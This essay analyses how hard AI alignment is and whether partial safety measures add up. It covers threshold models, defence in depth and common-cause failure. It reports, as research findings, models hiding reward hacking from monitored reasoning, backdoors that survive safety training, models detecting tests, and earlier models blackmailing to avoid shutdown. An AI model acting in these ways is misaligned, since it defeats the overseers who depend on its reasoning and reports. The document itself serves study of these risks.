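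Reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what people wanted, is one problem researchers can study early. Christiano expects them to reproduce it in weak systems and measure whether their remedies work. If AIs that only pretend to be aligned turn out to be a problem, he thinks researchers will more likely than not be able to study that in advance too. One critic replied that remedies may fail outside the laboratory. A tool that inspects an AI's internal workings, for example, could miss plans that the AI stores in notes on the internet. Christiano also concedes that the problem is harder for institutions to handle because nothing forces companies to solve it before they go ahead.

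Practice can help a lot even if there is only one critical try. Suppose a training method has 20 serious flaws, and each flaw still present at the critical try has an independent 30% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Flaws that researchers find and fix beforehand | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 15 | 17% |
| 18 | 49% |

Each repair multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.4. Someone who expects ten of the flaws to appear only in very powerful systems can therefore agree that early research helps and still think catastrophe is very likely. The disagreement is about how many flaws will stay hidden until systems are very powerful, which experiments on weak systems cannot easily settle.

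Some researchers now doubt that there will be a critical try at all. Transformer's 2026 news article *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, who thinks people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine. In his view, no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone, because models cost so much to build, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far improved very smoothly from one to the next. This is good evidence against a sudden takeover by one system, but weaker evidence against a point of no return, because people could also gradually lose the ability to correct AI as they hand more over to it.

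### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Even if partial alignment is useless and people get exactly one try, each piece of research can still have value, because nobody knows how much work a complete solution takes.

Let success require at least T units of effort, where T is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. If people put in e units in total, they succeed whenever T is no greater than e, so

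probability of success = P(T ≤ e) = e/100.

Going from 30 units to 31 makes a difference only if T lies between 30 and 31, which has a probability of 1%. Otherwise the extra unit is wasted, either because 30 units were already enough or because 31 are still too few. Nobody knows T in advance, so the extra unit raises the chance of success by one percentage point, as does every other unit from the first to the hundredth. The chance of success therefore rises in a straight line, even though the outcome is all or nothing for any given value of T.

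The line curves if some thresholds are more likely than others. In general, the next unit is worth the probability density of T at the current total. Suppose T follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Total effort so far | Chance of success | Gain from ten more units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.003% | 0.13 points |
| 20 units | 0.13% | 2.1 points |
| 30 units | 2.3% | 13.6 points |
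| 40 units | 16% | 34.1 points |
| 50 units | 50% | 34.1 points |
| 60 units | 84% | 13.6 points |

Here the all-or-nothing view is nearly right about small efforts. Doubling the total from 10 units to 20 adds about an eighth of a percentage point, compared with ten points under the flat distribution.

But effort is worth so little at the low end only because the bell curve leaves little doubt about where the threshold is. Suppose people have put in 20 units and their best guess for T is 80. If the standard deviation is 10, ten more units add about 0.00003 percentage points to the chance of reaching the threshold. If it is 30, they add 2.5 points, nearly 90,000 times as much. To dismiss a modest project because of the threshold, someone has to be confident that the threshold is far away, which is hard to justify for a kind of system that nobody has yet built.

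The value of early work also depends on how much work follows. In the bell-shaped case, if others later add 40 units, ten units today raise the final total from 40 to 50 and the chance of success from 16% to 50%. Even if the chance that anyone does the later work is only 10%, the early ten units are worth about 3.4 percentage points, so they are nearly worthless only if almost nothing follows them.

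### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built its early research strategy around uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Its March 2023 *Core views on AI safety* described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI.

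Suppose that each scenario has a probability of one third, and that in the intermediate scenario the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100 units. An extra unit of alignment work then raises the chance of success by a third of a percentage point, all of it from the intermediate scenario. Anthropic reasoned similarly and expected safety research to make the most difference in that scenario. One of its researchers said that opinion within the company averaged out to roughly equal probabilities for the scenarios, and that work in the more hopeful ones might raise the chance of success from, say, 20% to 30%.

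Research can also be useful in the pessimistic scenario, even if it can't make AI safe, because the failure of every method would be evidence that could persuade governments to stop development. But the worst scenarios may look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios are equally likely, and a model is certain to pass a safety test in the optimistic scenario because it is aligned, certain to pass in the pessimistic one because it can fool the testers, and 50% likely to pass in the intermediate one. A pass then raises the probability of both the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios from 33% to 40%. Anthropic hoped to tell these two scenarios apart with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

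Critics objected that the same company could not serve all three scenarios, because it was also building more powerful models. For example, its research might add ten percentage points to the chance of survival in the intermediate scenario, but by speeding up the race it might subtract 15 in the pessimistic one, where survival depends on stopping. If the three scenarios are weighted equally and the third is unaffected, the net loss is about 1.7 points. The threshold argument is a good case for alignment research, but it does not justify everything a company does to carry out that research.

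Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has since argued for aiming at a lower threshold. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that people need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, but they do not have to align a superintelligence themselves. He argues that they could check this AI's work because it would be at a human level in their own field, and that it could solve the rest of the problem if humans could.

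Evan Hubinger, another alignment team leader at Anthropic, supports this plan but thinks people should still work on the hard parts. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger points out that people would have to align the automated researcher first, which might require solving some of the hard problems. People who have not studied those problems will not know what to ask it for or how to judge its answers. They might also run out of time in a race. A reader of Leike's essay added that human scientists catch one another's mistakes because they make different ones, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

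### Work that misses the hard part

The calculation with units of effort assumes that every unit counts towards the same total. Soares denies this in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. His model is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but once people became clever enough, they invented birth control. If AI development goes the same way, a method that works only before the turn contributes nothing to the total, however many units of effort go into it.

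Soares reviewed the main research plans of the time and concluded that most did not address this problem. One proposal was to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them if they were plotting anything. He replied that keeping an AI truthful through the turn is at least as hard as keeping it pointed at any other goal, so the proposal assumes what it needs to achieve. He compared the field to pandemic planners who focus on getting people to eat more healthily.

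Soares does not think that only a complete solution counts, although his position sounds like the threshold claim. He praised one line of research as aimed at the real problem, although he expected it to fail, and said he would start to think the odds were favourable if there were about a hundred fairly uncorrelated projects like it. If 100 independent projects each have a 1% chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, which fits his estimate. He also strongly supports interpretability research, even if it never solves the problem, because better tools would help with other plans.

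Soares does not consider alignment extraordinarily difficult, either. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he says that people often misread his pessimism this way, and that a big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody works on the central technical challenges. He calls the outcome he expects "death by problem not assailed". This is an argument for moving effort to better projects, which can be done in small amounts.

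Christiano replied that he did not share the sense that there was a single bottleneck. He prefers to find the hardest difficulties that people can state concretely, work on those, and give up on an approach only when they can see where it gets stuck. Someone objected that stating the problem concretely might itself be the hard part, in which case people using this method would always work on the wrong thing. Christiano answered that a difficulty is concrete in his sense if people can give examples of it and show how it defeats particular approaches, even if they can't define it formally.

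Doubt about Soares's theory also weakens his conclusion. One of the researchers he criticised gave it roughly a 20% chance of being right. For someone with that estimate, work that would be useless after a sharp left turn still has 80% of the value it would have if the turn were impossible. People who think alignment has a hard part also disagree about what it is. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* repeats the complaint that most safety research misses the hard part, but locates it in reinforcement learning, the training of AI by reward. Someone unsure which theory is correct has a reason to support several kinds of research, including some that Soares would reject.

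His objection is strongest against projects whose supporters cannot say how their results would apply to more powerful systems. A project to make today's chatbots more polite may be worth doing for its own sake, but its cost and success are weak evidence of how much closer people are to aligning a superintelligence.

### Working for the worlds where one can win

If effort matters only when the threshold is within reach, it seems sensible to plan for the worlds where it is. Ladish's advice to play to one's outs, the cards that could still win a losing game, rests on this idea. A player who will lose unless the next card is a particular one should play as if that card were coming, because the player's choices make no difference if it isn't.

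Yudkowsky warned against a version of this in the "Death With Dignity" post. People tell themselves that if some unpleasant fact is true then everyone is doomed, so they may as well assume it is false. When they meet the next unpleasant fact, they do the same. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. Yudkowsky said that if there were a good argument for betting everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once.

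He also thinks people badly overrate their plans. In his view, a plan that seems 40% likely to work in a complicated, untested field has no real chance, and one that seemed certain to work even to him might have a 50% chance.

Ladish anticipated this objection in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, which tells readers not to bet on comfortable improbabilities and distinguishes these from things that have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires an alignment method, a cautious developer and an international agreement, each with an independent 20% chance, the chance of all three is 0.8%. A researcher who raises the chance of finding the method to 40% doubles this to 1.6%. The researcher can do so without believing that the other two will happen or doing anything that would be harmful if they did not.

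A convenient assumption is dangerous because acting on it can do harm if it is false. Suppose that alignment has a 20% chance of being easy, and that humanity's chance of survival is 60% if it is easy and 10% if it is not. Someone who assumes that alignment is easy proposes speeding up development so that a friendly company wins the race. This would raise the chance of survival from 60% to 70% if alignment is easy, but lower it from 10% to 5% if it is not. The plan looks beneficial to someone who considers only the easy case, but it lowers the overall chance of survival from 20% to 18%.

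Ladish is nearly right that he and Yudkowsky recommend the same strategy and differ only in mindset. Both want people to keep an accurate picture of their chances and do work that could matter if things go better than expected. But Ladish fears that people who hear that every plan will fail will stop looking for good ones, while Yudkowsky fears that they will settle on a bad one. Commenters on Ladish's post pointed out that card players know what is in the deck, while nobody knows all of humanity's outs, and that a hundred people each playing to a different out could get in one another's way. A commenter more sympathetic to Yudkowsky compared the best plans to tidying a computer program when nobody knows where the bugs are. Such work helps under many assumptions and does little damage if those assumptions are wrong.

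### How estimates of the difficulty moved in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence has made some researchers much more optimistic. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. At the midpoints of these ranges, that is a gain of about three and a half bits. Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job the month before because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Transformer reports both cases and gives some reasons for the optimism. Models trained on vast amounts of human writing pick up a good understanding of human values, which researchers in 2019 did not know how to teach, and companies have improved their safeguards from one model to the next.

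Garriga-Alonso's conclusion, like the pessimists', gives little reason for further work. More effort seems useless if people are far below the threshold, and it really is useless if they have already passed it. By Dalrymple's figures, however, there is still a 5–8% chance of extinction, so more work could in principle reduce the risk by up to 5–8 percentage points. That is a smaller possible gain than before, but still enormous by any ordinary standard.

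The best measurements of alignment come from AI companies. In the automated audits Leike describes, one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude models released in September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those released in May, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Some earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Fairly simple additions to the training data and rewards reduced such behaviour in Claude to almost nothing.

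A model could get better scores by recognising that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers looked for this and removed a set of training data that had made one model much more likely to notice tests. The model then noticed fewer tests and misbehaved less. Leike therefore thinks the improvement is mostly real, though he does not vouch for other companies' models.

Leike nevertheless called this alignment "on easy mode", because in January 2026 people could still read and understand most of what the models did. Once people can no longer do that, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team had also spent much of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer, and had made little progress.

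Hubinger went back to three ways in which he had thought, in early 2024, that training might produce a misaligned AI.

| Possible source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Rewards that bring out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Rewards for long tasks in the real world, which favour seeking power | 20–25% | Still the greatest worry, and hardly tested yet |

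The good news comes mostly from the areas where Hubinger had expected the least trouble. An AI trained to run a business for years would learn to gather money and influence, and might learn to hide its real goals, but companies had done little training of that kind. One critic replies that there is already evidence about the hard parts. Early pessimists expected intelligent machines to pursue a single goal ruthlessly, whereas the systems companies have built behave much more like people. This should lower estimates of the danger somewhat, but the evidence comes from systems trained mainly on human writing, and Hubinger's main worry is what happens as other kinds of training grow.

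Hubinger places alignment on a scale of difficulty devised by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic. The scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famously hard question in theoretical computer science), to impossible. He thinks the evidence does not rule out that alignment is as hard as Apollo. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 forum post, tries to put numbers on the scale, using rough estimates its author got from AI models.

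| Project | Person-years of work |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million |
| AI safety so far | 3,600–27,000 |

The post's author guesses that alignment is 10–20% done. If people have put in about 10,000 person-years, the middle of the author's range, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000, more than steam-engine safety took and far less than Apollo. This assumes that progress is proportional to effort, which is not always true. Mathematicians had spent only about 3,000–6,000 person-years on P versus NP, and they lacked a new idea. The author doubts that alignment depends on one such discovery, because safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions, but still does not expect the work to be finished in time. The author wants the field to more than double its growth rate and, if possible, gain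 more time.

Progress in alignment may also be real but too slow. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak writes that more capable models have been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If the chance of a serious failure halved each year while the damage from one tripled, the expected harm would grow by 50% a year.

Even an easy alignment problem could go unsolved. Steam engines worked for a long time before people stopped them from exploding. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at about 10% even in that case, because companies and governments might still fail to do what is needed. A commenter objected that if alignment were that easy, people could test their methods on weaker systems and would not face a critical try. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI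 alignment on purpose*, cannot see how the chance of extinction could be below 25% on the current path, and says that if humanity survives, it will be through luck.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. He estimates that international coordination and large investments in safety could lower the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, which is close to what Dalrymple expects with no further progress in alignment.

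## When safety measures add up and when they do not

The effort Greenblatt has in mind would combine many measures, none of them reliable alone. A company might train a model to behave well, use a second system to monitor it, and keep staff ready to shut the model down. Each safeguard has gaps, but the others may catch some of what it misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. Nuclear power stations, for example, have surveillance systems and emergency plans as well as reliable reactors. People often picture the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes in all the slices line up.

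Defence in depth would let several mediocre safety measures together protect as well as one excellent measure, as the incremental view requires. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail at once in only one in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all of them fail 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

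### Common-cause failure

Real safeguards usually fall between these extremes. Suppose that each of three safeguards fails 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Now add a 10% chance of a common-cause failure, a single cause that defeats every safeguard at once. A model might learn to deceive all its overseers, or a company might switch everything off to win a race. In the other 90% of cases the safeguards fail independently, as before. The chance that nothing stops the accident is then

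0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 0.124, or about 12%.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

A fourth safeguard removes 70% of the remaining risk if all the failures are independent, but only about 14% with the common cause. Adding more safeguards of the same kind cannot bring the risk below 10%, but halving the chance of the common cause would lower the risk with three safeguards from 12.4% to 7.6%.

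Safeguards can also fail together because alignment is hard. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each safeguard fails 10% of the time if alignment is easy and 50% if it is hard. Each still fails 30% of the time on average, but all three now fail together 6.3% of the time, more than twice as often as if their failures were independent. If the first two have failed, alignment is almost certainly hard, and the third has a 48% chance of failing too.

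*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The paper estimates each one's chance of working if the earlier ones have failed, which accounts for the possibility that one failure makes another more likely. If these chances were all equal, each would have to be about 68% to bring the total risk down to about 1%.

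Anyone who counts safeguards as adding up therefore has to show how often each one works when the others fail. They cannot get this from an average failure rate, however accurate. They also have to show that people will not respond to a new safeguard by taking more risks. In the example with a common cause, the fourth safeguard lowers the risk from 12.4% to 10.7%. If the company then put its system into dangerous situations a fifth more often, the risk would rise to 12.9%.

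### Prevention, response and resilience

Safeguards are less likely to share a weakness if they work at different stages of a catastrophe. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three stages, in which a catastrophe starts causing damage, reaches a global scale, and then reaches everyone. Humanity has a layer of defence at each stage. It can prevent the catastrophe from starting, respond before it becomes global, or be resilient enough for some people to survive and recover.

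Suppose that an engineered pandemic has a 10% chance of starting, a 20% chance of becoming global if it starts, and a 5% chance of killing everyone if it becomes global. The chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%. *Defense in depth*, a short summary of the framework, points out that halving any of these figures halves the chance of extinction. This is why Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. The figures can be multiplied even if the layers are not independent, because each figure assumes that the earlier layers have failed.

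The equality between the layers holds only for extinction. Halving the chance that pandemics start also prevents deaths from pandemics that would not have killed everyone, whereas a well-stocked refuge helps only in the rare case where nearly everyone else dies.

The framework fits AI less well than it fits disease. Unlike a virus, a hostile superintelligence could search for survivors. It could also disable potential responders before doing anything they would notice. If it had a 90% chance of getting past each of the last two layers, nearly all the protection would have to come from prevention. The later layers protect more against weaker systems, such as one that could shut down a power grid but could not outwit the engineers who restore it.

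### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Most technical work on alignment belongs to the first layer, and Dung and Mai examined whether its techniques share weaknesses. They used the research literature to judge which of seven techniques might fail under each of seven conditions.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. With human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. With AI feedback, another AI gives the ratings, following rules that people wrote. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system, in the hope that the system will do better than its supervisor.

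In the safety method called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs. Developers then train a stronger AI on the results and repeat the process. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them. Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

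| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; unclear for debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI |
| AIs start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
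| AIs collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes misbehaviour in many areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

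(Dung and Mai's own table differs from their text in three places. It clears iterated amplification of deception and collusion, and marks Scientist AI as unclear on extreme capability, but in the text they describe all three as possible weaknesses. The table above follows the text.)

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven weaknesses, so a company that uses all three has much less protection than it might think. Dung and Mai explain that all three rely on the same basic training method, and on people or AIs being able to judge answers they could not have produced. Scientist AI avoids most of these weaknesses, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and a company in a race has little reason to choose it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might choose it instead.

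Dung and Mai's most encouraging finding is that only the last condition in the table clearly threatens both debate and representation engineering. But they knew of no case in which anyone had built debate into a highly capable general system, so the two techniques might not work together in practice.

They also conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with common weaknesses. If a company's existing safeguards all fail together in 10% of cases, a new safeguard that fails in exactly those cases adds nothing. One that fails half the time, but independently of the others, cuts the risk to 5%.

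The study has serious limits, most of which Dung and Mai acknowledge. They ran no experiments, and they call their judgements exploratory and uncertain. They count a weakness if there is a non-negligible chance that the technique fails under that condition, which could mean 2% or 90%, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from their table. Two techniques that share a weakness might still fail on different occasions. The study also leaves out monitoring, safety tests and regulation, some of which might catch problems that training misses. It gives good reason to doubt that the cheapest techniques fail independently, but it does not show how strongly their failures are linked.

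Dung and Mai also cite some experimental evidence, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues of models with a "backdoor" that made them misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. Training on human feedback, on examples of good answers, and against deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour could all fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination. Multiplying the three failure rates together would have given far too low an estimate of the chance that all three would fail.

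### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

One safeguard can also weaken another. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AIs can check that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues call this a promising but imperfect safeguard in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and recommend using it alongside others. They also warn that it may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

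Google has since measured the effect of one such decision. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's safety work on its new model. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes them. In a small training run, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model could avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by leaving the hacking out of its reasoning.

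During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged progress only by what the model wrote in its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working well. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

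Suppose a monitor catches every hack the model mentions and misses the rest. The share it misses rises from about 11 in 100 to 36 in 100. A penalty with this side effect would have to cut hacking by more than two-thirds to keep the number of undetected hacks from growing. If hacking instead rose by 26%, as the signs in the solutions suggest, the number of undetected hacks roughly quadrupled.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But it shows why people cannot judge a safeguard only by how much bad behaviour they still see.

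Safeguards can also weaken as models improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Such weaknesses may go unnoticed for a while. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and that nobody knew this when it was released because no test for it existed yet.

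### The doomed climber

A safeguard that works exactly as intended might still do harm. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures could make an AI catastrophe worse by delaying it. They present this as a philosophical puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, but they were disturbed by how hard it was to refute.

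They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Without it she will break a few bones, and with it she may die, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

The argument about AI has four premises.

1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
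3. AI can be expected to be more powerful at its first failure if people take safety measures than if they do not.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that people should not take the safety measures. Cappelen and his co-authors define a "failure" as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, though they think other definitions would work too.

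To see how the second and third premises work together, suppose that AI has a 10% chance of failing each year and that safety measures halve that chance. The average wait for the first failure rises from 10 years to 20. If the damage a failure can do doubles every two years, a failure in year 10 is 32 times as bad as one today, and a failure in year 20 is about 1,000 times as bad.

The argument applies only where a safeguard lets the dangerous thing keep growing. Sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous later, and locking a front door does not make burglars more powerful.

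### Three replies and their answers

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, holism and mitigation.

An optimist, who denies that failure is certain, has to claim that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Making disasters rarer is not enough, because a longer wait makes the next disaster worse. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that it will, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, such as the programmers who write it and the switches that cut the power. They also think near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than damage, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard takes more skill than hitting the wall. If people used AI to strengthen their defences, attack and defence might stay level on average, but a brief imbalance between two very powerful sides could cause a disaster.

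The point about fallible people and equipment describes a common-cause failure. If every safeguard depends on the same few people, the yearly risk cannot fall below the chance that those people make a serious mistake. If the yearly risk always stays above some fixed level greater than zero, failure is certain in the end. But this assumes that people must keep controlling ever more powerful systems. *AI Survival Stories*, which Cappelen and Hawthorne also co-wrote, includes possibilities in which people don't have to do this, because powerful AI never arrives or because its goals keep it from destroying humanity. The climbing paper sets aside for later work the possibility that people cannot or will not build extremely powerful AI.

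A holist accepts that safety measures may make the first failure worse but objects to judging them by that failure alone. One version of this objection is that people learn from failure, so a climber who breaks an ankle will take more care than one who only gets a bruise. Cappelen and his co-authors answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This answer is weak because it treats the climbs as unrelated, when the holist's objection is that one climb can change the next. Cappelen and his co-authors concede that they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks a severe failure would end climbing for good, although they find the idea naive.

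Another version is that AI's benefits before the catastrophe might outweigh the catastrophe. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that this is too speculative to rely on, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

The best holist reply uses an example about a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Somebody can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, yet it obviously saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and his co-authors agree, but answer that real cases are less certain, because the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. By these figures, letting the village die would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of the attack on the town by more than about seven percentage points. Whether preventing an early disaster saves lives overall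 therefore depends on how much people would learn from it, which the four premises do not settle.

The third reply, mitigation, is to limit the damage instead of preventing the failure, for example by putting a net under the climber. In Cotton-Barratt's framework, this corresponds to response and resilience. Cappelen and his co-authors do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing antiviral drugs when an AI is about to infect someone. But they expect mitigation to be even harder than prevention in a major catastrophe, because some damage, including death, cannot be undone.

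They add that mitigation may change when failures happen. Suppose a failure was certain in year 10 and a measure made it equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15. If damage doubles every two years, the expected damage nearly triples, because the late failure adds far more damage than the early one avoids. This could happen, but they give little reason to think nets and antivirals usually have this effect. They also accept that some measures both prevent and mitigate. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so the handles might be a good idea overall.

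### Whether failure is certain and harm keeps growing

The two-rate model shows how much depends on the first premise. Let failures arrive at rate h and lasting safety at rate s, and let the damage from a failure grow at rate g, starting from 1 today. The expected damage from the first failure is the chance of a failure at each moment multiplied by the damage at that moment, added up over all future time. If h + s is greater than g, this comes to

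h/(h + s − g).

With damage growing at 2% a year, halving the failure rate from 10% to 5% has the following effect.

| Yearly rate at which lasting safety arrives | Expected damage at a 10% failure rate | At a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4% | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

As Cappelen and his co-authors say, if lasting safety never arrives, failure is certain and the safeguard makes the first failure worse. In this model, the safeguard reduces the expected damage only if safety arrives at a faster rate than damage grows. That condition is hard to meet if AI improves quickly. Damage that doubles every two years grows at about 35% a year, and few people expect lasting safety to arrive at that rate. Denying that failure is certain therefore does not by itself answer the argument.

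The second premise is more doubtful over the long run, because the damage cannot grow forever. If a failure today would kill 10,000 people and that number doubled every two years, a failure would kill everyone alive after about 39 years. From then on, delay could hardly raise the death toll, and it would give people more years to live. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a maximum level of damage, the argument applies only until the climber reaches a height from which a fall might be fatal. They doubt that AI has such a maximum, since it could enslave or torture people instead of killing them. That would be worse than extinction, but they would need to show that more powerful systems are more likely to enslave or torture people.

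Like the argument, the formula also counts only the first failure. A fall from four feet ends the climb, but an accident that killed 10,000 people might not end the development of AI. Suppose that development has two stages. A failure in the first can kill many people but not everyone, and a failure in the second kills everyone. Each stage has a 40% chance of failure, and safeguards halve that chance where they work. The chance of extinction then depends on whether an accident in the first stage would stop development before the second.

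| Chance that an early accident stops development | No safeguards | Safeguards work only in the first stage | Safeguards work in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24% | 32% | 16% |
| 10% | 38.4% | 39.2% | 19.6% |
| 0% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Only the safeguards that stop working in the second stage raise the chance of extinction. They raise it by eight percentage points if an early accident would certainly have stopped development, and by less than one point if it would have done so one time in ten. In that case they also halve the chance of an early accident, which could save a great many lives. Safeguards that keep working lower the chance of extinction in every row.

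The argument therefore counts most against methods that work on today's models but will fail on much stronger ones. Dung and Mai give human feedback as an example, because people cannot reliably rate answers far beyond their own abilities. If feedback makes models polite enough for a company to sell more capable ones, it may help the company advance towards models that feedback cannot make safe. The argument counts less against research into methods that would still work at the second stage, even if that research also makes today's models safer.

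*AI Survival Stories* suggests that a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade humanity to ban powerful AI. In a published reply, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh agrees about reflection but sees two problems with hoping for accidents. The accident would have to be bad enough to bring about a ban but not bad enough to destroy humanity, and nobody can reliably arrange that. And a regulator who kept safety rules weak to allow an accident would be using its victims merely as a means to protect everyone else. The same moral objection applies to withholding safeguards from AI on the grounds that an early failure would be smaller than a later one.

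Vredenburgh also doubts that there is always an early warning of danger. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually reduced the cash they held in reserve. For a long time they could borrow from one another when they ran short, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. Once the system passed its tipping point, a shock could bring down much of it at once. If societies come to depend on AI in the same way, leaving out safeguards may not cause a small accident first that people could learn from. Vredenburgh recommends testing how well the whole system would withstand a shock, as central banks now do with stress tests.

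Finally, some safety measures limit how powerful AI becomes, and the third premise does not hold for them. A treaty that kept AI at its present level would be more like a rule against climbing above four feet than like chalk. Cappelen and his co-authors accept that their argument might support a ban on some kinds of AI research or restrictions on computer hardware.

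## Do partial measures lead to stronger ones or take their place?

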